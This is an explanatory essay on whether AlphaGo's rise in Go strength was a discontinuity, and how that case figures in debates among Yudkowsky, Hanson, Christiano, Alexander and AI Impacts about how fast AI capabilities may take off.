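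Human data was another resource. AlphaGo's policy network learned from 160,000 games by strong amateurs on KGS, and Brundage suggested that AlphaGo might have depended on them. AlphaGo Zero later showed that human games weren't necessary, since it started from random play and learned only by playing itself.

But the later versions also took much more computing power to train. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, examined how the computing power used to train large models had grown over time. One of them was sympathetic to the view that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were off the trend. Including the two programs didn't change the median growth rate, but it made the data much noisier, and the trend line for record-setting models fitted much better without them. AlphaGo's ratings therefore rose steeply after 2015 partly because its training used an unusual amount of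 computing power, so the rise isn't a good measure of how fast Go software was improving.

### Progress inside DeepMind

The public record shows when DeepMind announced its results, which was after it achieved them. The Fan Hui match ended on 9 October 2015, but Silver and colleagues did not publish until 28 January 2016. For almost four months, the best Go program known to the public was more than a thousand Elo points weaker than AlphaGo.

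Some commentators suppose that AlphaGo improved smoothly inside DeepMind and that only outsiders saw a jump. Little evidence is available to check this. Tests of AlphaGo with parts removed gave ratings between 1,457 and 2,890, but DeepMind made those versions from the finished program, so the ratings don't show how strong AlphaGo was at each stage of development. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, asks how many designs DeepMind tried and how good the second-best one was. Progress was probably gradual if the team discarded many designs of increasing strength, but there may have been a jump inside DeepMind too if the second-best design was barely stronger than Crazy Stone.

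The best evidence of how fast the AlphaGo team was improving is that its policy network was about 660 points stronger than the team's earlier network. The earlier network was presented at a conference in 2015, the same year as the Fan Hui match, so the improvement probably took about a year. That is roughly four times the 166 points a year that the best public programs had been gaining, although the 660-point gain is for networks playing without search.

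Publishing more often would also have changed the result of AI Impacts' test. Suppose DeepMind had released a version with only the policy network in mid-2015, at 2,416 points, and the full single-machine version that October. The public would have seen two steps of just under 500 points, each worth about three years of progress at the earlier rate, instead of one step worth almost six. Progress would have been just as fast but would have looked more like the start of a steeper trend than a single jump.

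## How AlphaGo is used in arguments about takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, people would have little warning, and whoever built the first such system could be far ahead of everyone else. In a slow one, weaker systems would change the world first, and people could learn from them. People who expect either kind of takeoff argue from past inventions, and AlphaGo is one of the few examples from AI.

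The best-known version of this dispute began in 2008 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson. The blogger Scott Alexander retells it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Yudkowsky thought AI would become vastly superhuman within a few hours to a few years of reaching human level (known as "foom"). Hanson expected a transformation like the Industrial Revolution, taking decades and driven by many people's inventions.

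### Go as a warning sign

Yudkowsky first made an argument based on AlphaGo on Facebook on 27 January 2016, as news of the Fan Hui match broke. He wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. People play Go largely by intuition, and the way their brains learn it also works for many other tasks. AlphaGo's neural networks seemed to do something similar, and a single DeepMind design had already learned to play many Atari games. Yudkowsky concluded that researchers might be close to the basic methods behind human intelligence, so AGI might be near. He also concluded that AI can jump ahead of a trend without improving itself.

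The claim that AlphaGo came a decade early is the weakest part of this argument. Yudkowsky credited the figure to DeepMind, but DeepMind was describing what people had expected rather than a trend. Compared with the trend in ratings since 2006, AlphaGo was five or six years early.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs were gaining about one dan a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about ten years. But the best programs were already 6 dan on KGS, and a top professional is only about three amateur ranks above that, which would take about three years at the same rate. Bostrom may have arrived at ten years by treating each professional rank as if it were as wide as an amateur one.

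A commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, objected that Yudkowsky's argument proves too much. When programs beat professionals at chess, someone could have said that searching through many possibilities was the foundation of intelligence, and that Go would soon follow because Go and chess players have the same kind of brain. Someone could have made the same argument when Monte Carlo programs reached strong amateur level, since amateurs and professionals also have the same kind of brain. This is a good objection to drawing such broad conclusions from one game, but it is weaker against the Atari evidence, because chess programs had not used one learning method to master dozens of different games.

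AI Impacts discusses a related idea, that the thinking needed for Go may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. If so, intelligence might be simple enough for someone to discover in one step. The group replies that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps have been rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if simple inventions caused jumps more often than its case studies suggest.

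### One company ahead of the rest

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written during the match against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky (2016) noted that DeepMind got an exciting result, put in more research and computing power, and five months later was beating one of the world's best players. He thought the same could happen with a more general system. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs, and it had used few of the refinements in the best open-source ones. In his view, one company with a big insight had overtaken the whole field, as he had predicted and Hanson had not.

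Yudkowsky also argued that AI spends little time near human level, and joked that programs had been about as good as the best Go players for one week in late January. After Lee won the fourth game, he added a note saying that this partly invalidated the article, and that people might be able to exploit flaws in mostly superhuman programs for longer than he had thought.

AlphaGo passed the best professionals quickly, gaining about 600 Elo points between its two matches. This is compatible with Grace's finding that Go programs took more than thirty years to cross the human range, because top professionals occupy only a small part of that range.

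*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) made the case against Hanson more fully. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to hold that AI would depend mainly on accumulated knowledge about each subject and on specialised components from many companies, so a single laboratory with a better design should not get far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero used no human games, replaced AlphaGo's separate networks with one, passed human level after three days of self-play, and became the strongest version yet. Yudkowsky took this to show that, in Go at least, a better design had helped more than centuries of human knowledge.

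Yudkowsky also stressed that in two years, without any AI improving itself, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them. He admitted that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn from its own games, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He had not predicted its progress, and had lost money betting against it.

The three days are less impressive than they sound, because DeepMind used an unusual amount of computing power in that time. DeepMind's lead was also short: Zen and Fine Art took only about a year and a half to roughly match the version that beat Lee. But both had adopted neural networks after DeepMind published its methods, so their progress doesn't show how long other companies would have taken on their own.

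### Hanson's reply

Hanson argued in 2016 that a big leap by a small team, like the one in Go, is normal for a single product, since one good idea can greatly improve a washing machine or a piece of software. A nation's economy grows more steadily because it combines so many products that no single idea matters much. A Go program is like one product, while an AI that could do nearly every mental task in the economy would be as broad as a nation. Hanson therefore expected such an AI to come from many teams sharing their work, with none of them far ahead.

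Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recorded a related argument in its notes from a conversation with Hanson in April 2016. He thought the human brain consists of many different modules, several of which may contribute to a single task. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from an improvement to any one of them. If a job has ten equally long steps, making one of them instantaneous speeds up the whole job by only 11 per cent. Playing Go consists entirely of choosing moves, so getting better at choosing them improves performance on the whole task.

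After AlphaGo Zero, Hanson added that computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool and saw no reason to think it was close to the last one needed. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways.

Some readers on LessWrong thought this understated the result's importance. DeepMind had made its program stronger by removing parts, and similar networks had already succeeded at Atari games and image recognition. One reader suggested that a fairer test would be whether AI systems become more capable over many years without becoming more complicated.

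Yudkowsky had partly anticipated Hanson's reply. He argued that if AI progress is slow and needs contributions from a whole economy even once machines have human-like generality, it should not look so fast and so concentrated in one company before then. This makes Go relevant, but only weakly, because Hanson's argument already allows for large leaps in narrow products.

Language models are a better test of Hanson's argument than AlphaGo because they can do a much wider range of tasks. In 2021 Yudkowsky cited OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as evidence against Hanson's emphasis on specialised systems. One network could write essays, translate and produce simple code, which is much harder for Hanson to explain than a strong Go program. But that breadth doesn't imply that one company will get far ahead of the others, and several companies have since built similar models.

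The disagreement affects when people should work on AI risk. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said it was too early to put a lot of effort into the risks of AI, because people would understand the problem better later. Waiting makes sense only if takeoff is slow enough for people to act on what they learn.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky said about Go

By 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was the main defender of gradual progress. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At current rates, doubling takes about 25 years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

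In written exchanges that year, Yudkowsky used Go to argue against the idea that large effects must follow smaller ones. He said AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. A system with 95 per cent of the technology behind a dangerous AI might therefore have much less than 95 per cent of that AI's abilities, and give little warning.

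He was right that the ingredients were familiar. But AlphaGo without its value network still had about half of the full version's lead over Crazy Stone, so in this case a program with only some of the new technology still gained some of the strength.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He started from Grace's trend of about one stone a year and put the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four or five stones above the programs of 2012. Nearly four years separated them, and one stone of the gain came from more computing power, so that version was roughly on trend. AlphaGo Zero, which he called AlphaZero, departed further from the trend, and he first estimated that it was five or six years early.

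He then repeated the calculation in Elo points, and the answer grew. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, by his account, and earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years

Christiano subtracted at least two years for faster hardware and some more because self-play inflates ratings, which left seven to nine years. In a later edit he gave ten years as his best guess and agreed that this was "a lot bigger than 5". His estimate may still be too low, because DeepMind had tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. Counting from that version subtracts at most three years, which gives at least 13 years before the corrections for hardware and self-play. But the calculation treats two years of successive AlphaGo versions as a single advance.

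Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure of progress and suspected that someone had chosen the measure in hindsight to make AlphaGo seem predictable. Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed difference in Elo, and that Grace had published the trend before AlphaGo existed. Yudkowsky's better point was that he could not remember anyone in AI announcing, a year beforehand, that programs were about to beat professionals. He asked whether Christiano had predicted it. Christiano went to search his old comments. In an earlier exchange, he had already said that he shouldn't get much credit for explaining Go after the fact.

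Yudkowsky's memory of the forecasts may also have been wrong. He recalled that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had given AlphaGo about a 20 per cent chance against Lee Sedol. A reader found that the forecasts on the sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus were 65 and 64 per cent just before the match. Yudkowsky answered that those sites were open to everyone and that he had meant only the superforecasters. Other readers thought the real surprise had come earlier, with the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui.

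### Little money and a lot of money

Christiano did not expect an AlphaGo-like jump near AGI, mainly because AI would by then be receiving far more investment than Go had. Individuals and very small teams had set the earlier records in Go, so many improvements were still easy to find when a large laboratory arrived. By the time AI can transform the economy, he expected companies to be spending hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars on it. They would already have made the easy improvements, and no newcomer could get years ahead just by making a serious effort. He pointed to translation, self-driving cars and image recognition, where many people worked and progress had been slow and difficult.

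This fits Brundage's explanation that AlphaGo's jump came partly from a sudden increase in effort. It is also a problem for critics of gradual progress, who want to generalise from a field in which almost nobody was spending money.

Yudkowsky replied that heavy investment in a field does not mean that every promising idea gets funded. Companies were already spending billions on better software before AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with that much hardware was trying to build a system like it. Trillions of dollars could likewise go into AI while the design that matters most gets very little. Building on this objection, one LessWrong reader noted that Christiano's prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field, and gave the example of start-ups that succeed where large companies have failed. Another suggested that the industry might concentrate on immediately useful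 AI and neglect a deeper kind that has little commercial value until it is finished.

Go can't settle this disagreement, because Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views are both consistent with a jump in a neglected field. A jump of several years in a field where many well-funded teams were competing on the same task would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Christiano accepted a conditional version of the argument, saying that if AI's ability to improve AI developed as AlphaZero had, it would happen extremely fast. But he thought such jumps become much rarer as a technology becomes more important and attracts more people.

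### Alexander and the graph of gradual progress

Alexander has used Go on both sides of the debate about takeoff speed. In a Q&A about superintelligence, he used it as an example of how suddenly AI can overtake people. He described how a program won a prize in 1997 for beating an 11-year-old with an 11-stone handicap. Eighteen years later, programs went within six months from never having won an even game against a professional to beating Lee Sedol.

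He reconsidered after seeing Grace's graphs, in which chess programs took about fifty years to go from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Go programs had also improved fairly gradually until AlphaGo, which he still called a pretty big leap. He had been convinced by the argument that the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, so AI should cross the human range almost at once. The graphs made him consider that human ability might vary far more than this argument suggests.

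He thought this was both good and bad news for takeoff speed. AI might take a long time to cross the human range in science or politics, as it did in chess. But if evolution produced such large differences in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase from the right starting point.

By 2022 Alexander was calling AlphaGo a truly discontinuous improvement, though he gave no calculation and still found Christiano's overall view more likely. He also quoted the writer Gwern Branwen, who objected to dismissing AlphaGo as the continuation of a trend. Progress with Monte Carlo tree search had stalled, and programs using only that method still could not beat human champions in 2021. The trend continued because somebody found a new method, which was not guaranteed. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that a result on trend was bound to happen, but it doesn't make the jump any larger.

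The six-month story came up again in 2025, in the comments on MIRI's essay *The Problem*. One commenter suggested that Go programs had gone instantly from useless as training partners to far better than any human one. Another replied that Zen was already stronger than the vast majority of hobby players in 2011, and that by 2014 it was useful even to people preparing to qualify as professionals. The second commenter accepted Alexander's dates but said his account makes progress look more abrupt by leaving out the years when programs were about as good as strong amateurs. Like Christiano, they also thought that if strong Go programs had been worth a lot of money, people would have built them earlier and the last steps would have taken longer.

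### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts starts from how often technological progress jumps suddenly. In April 2020, Grace reported that the group had studied 37 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities and another five that caused moderate, robust ones. Many of these trends were included because somebody had suggested that they contained a jump, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower.

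Some of the ten cases resemble AlphaGo. Grace noted that new superconductors and the Egyptian pyramids seem to have brought a faster rate of progress more than a single leap. The first nuclear weapons followed a huge increase in spending. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, and in 1945 nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. AlphaGo's jump was small compared with that one. Yudkowsky cites the atomic bomb as a model for AGI, while Christiano regards it as the most extreme case that is still plausible.

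AlexNet is a closer comparison. This neural network won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. Christiano named it as the clearest case of an early system that quickly changed people's minds. AI Impacts did not find a jump of ten years or more over the earlier trend, so a result can change a field's expectations without being far ahead of its trend.

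AI Impacts has not checked whether AlphaZero was ahead of its trend. The group reasons that even if it was, one large jump among recent advances in many areas would not make further jumps in AI much more likely, and would give no reason to expect one at any particular point. A jump in something people had already been trying to improve would be stronger evidence. It would also suggest that the many people who expect AI to jump are right, even though the group has found none of their explicit arguments convincing.

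If AI Impacts added Go to chess and image recognition, it would have three AI trends with either zero or one substantial discontinuity among them. Even one in three would be weak evidence, since the reason people want to measure Go is that it looked like a jump.

Researchers now apply the same kind of measurement to current models. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. Its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. A seven-month lead is far below both AI Impacts' threshold of ten years and AlphaGo's five or six years. But the faster a field is moving, the fewer years of progress a given improvement represents, so a seven-month lead can still be a large gain in ability.
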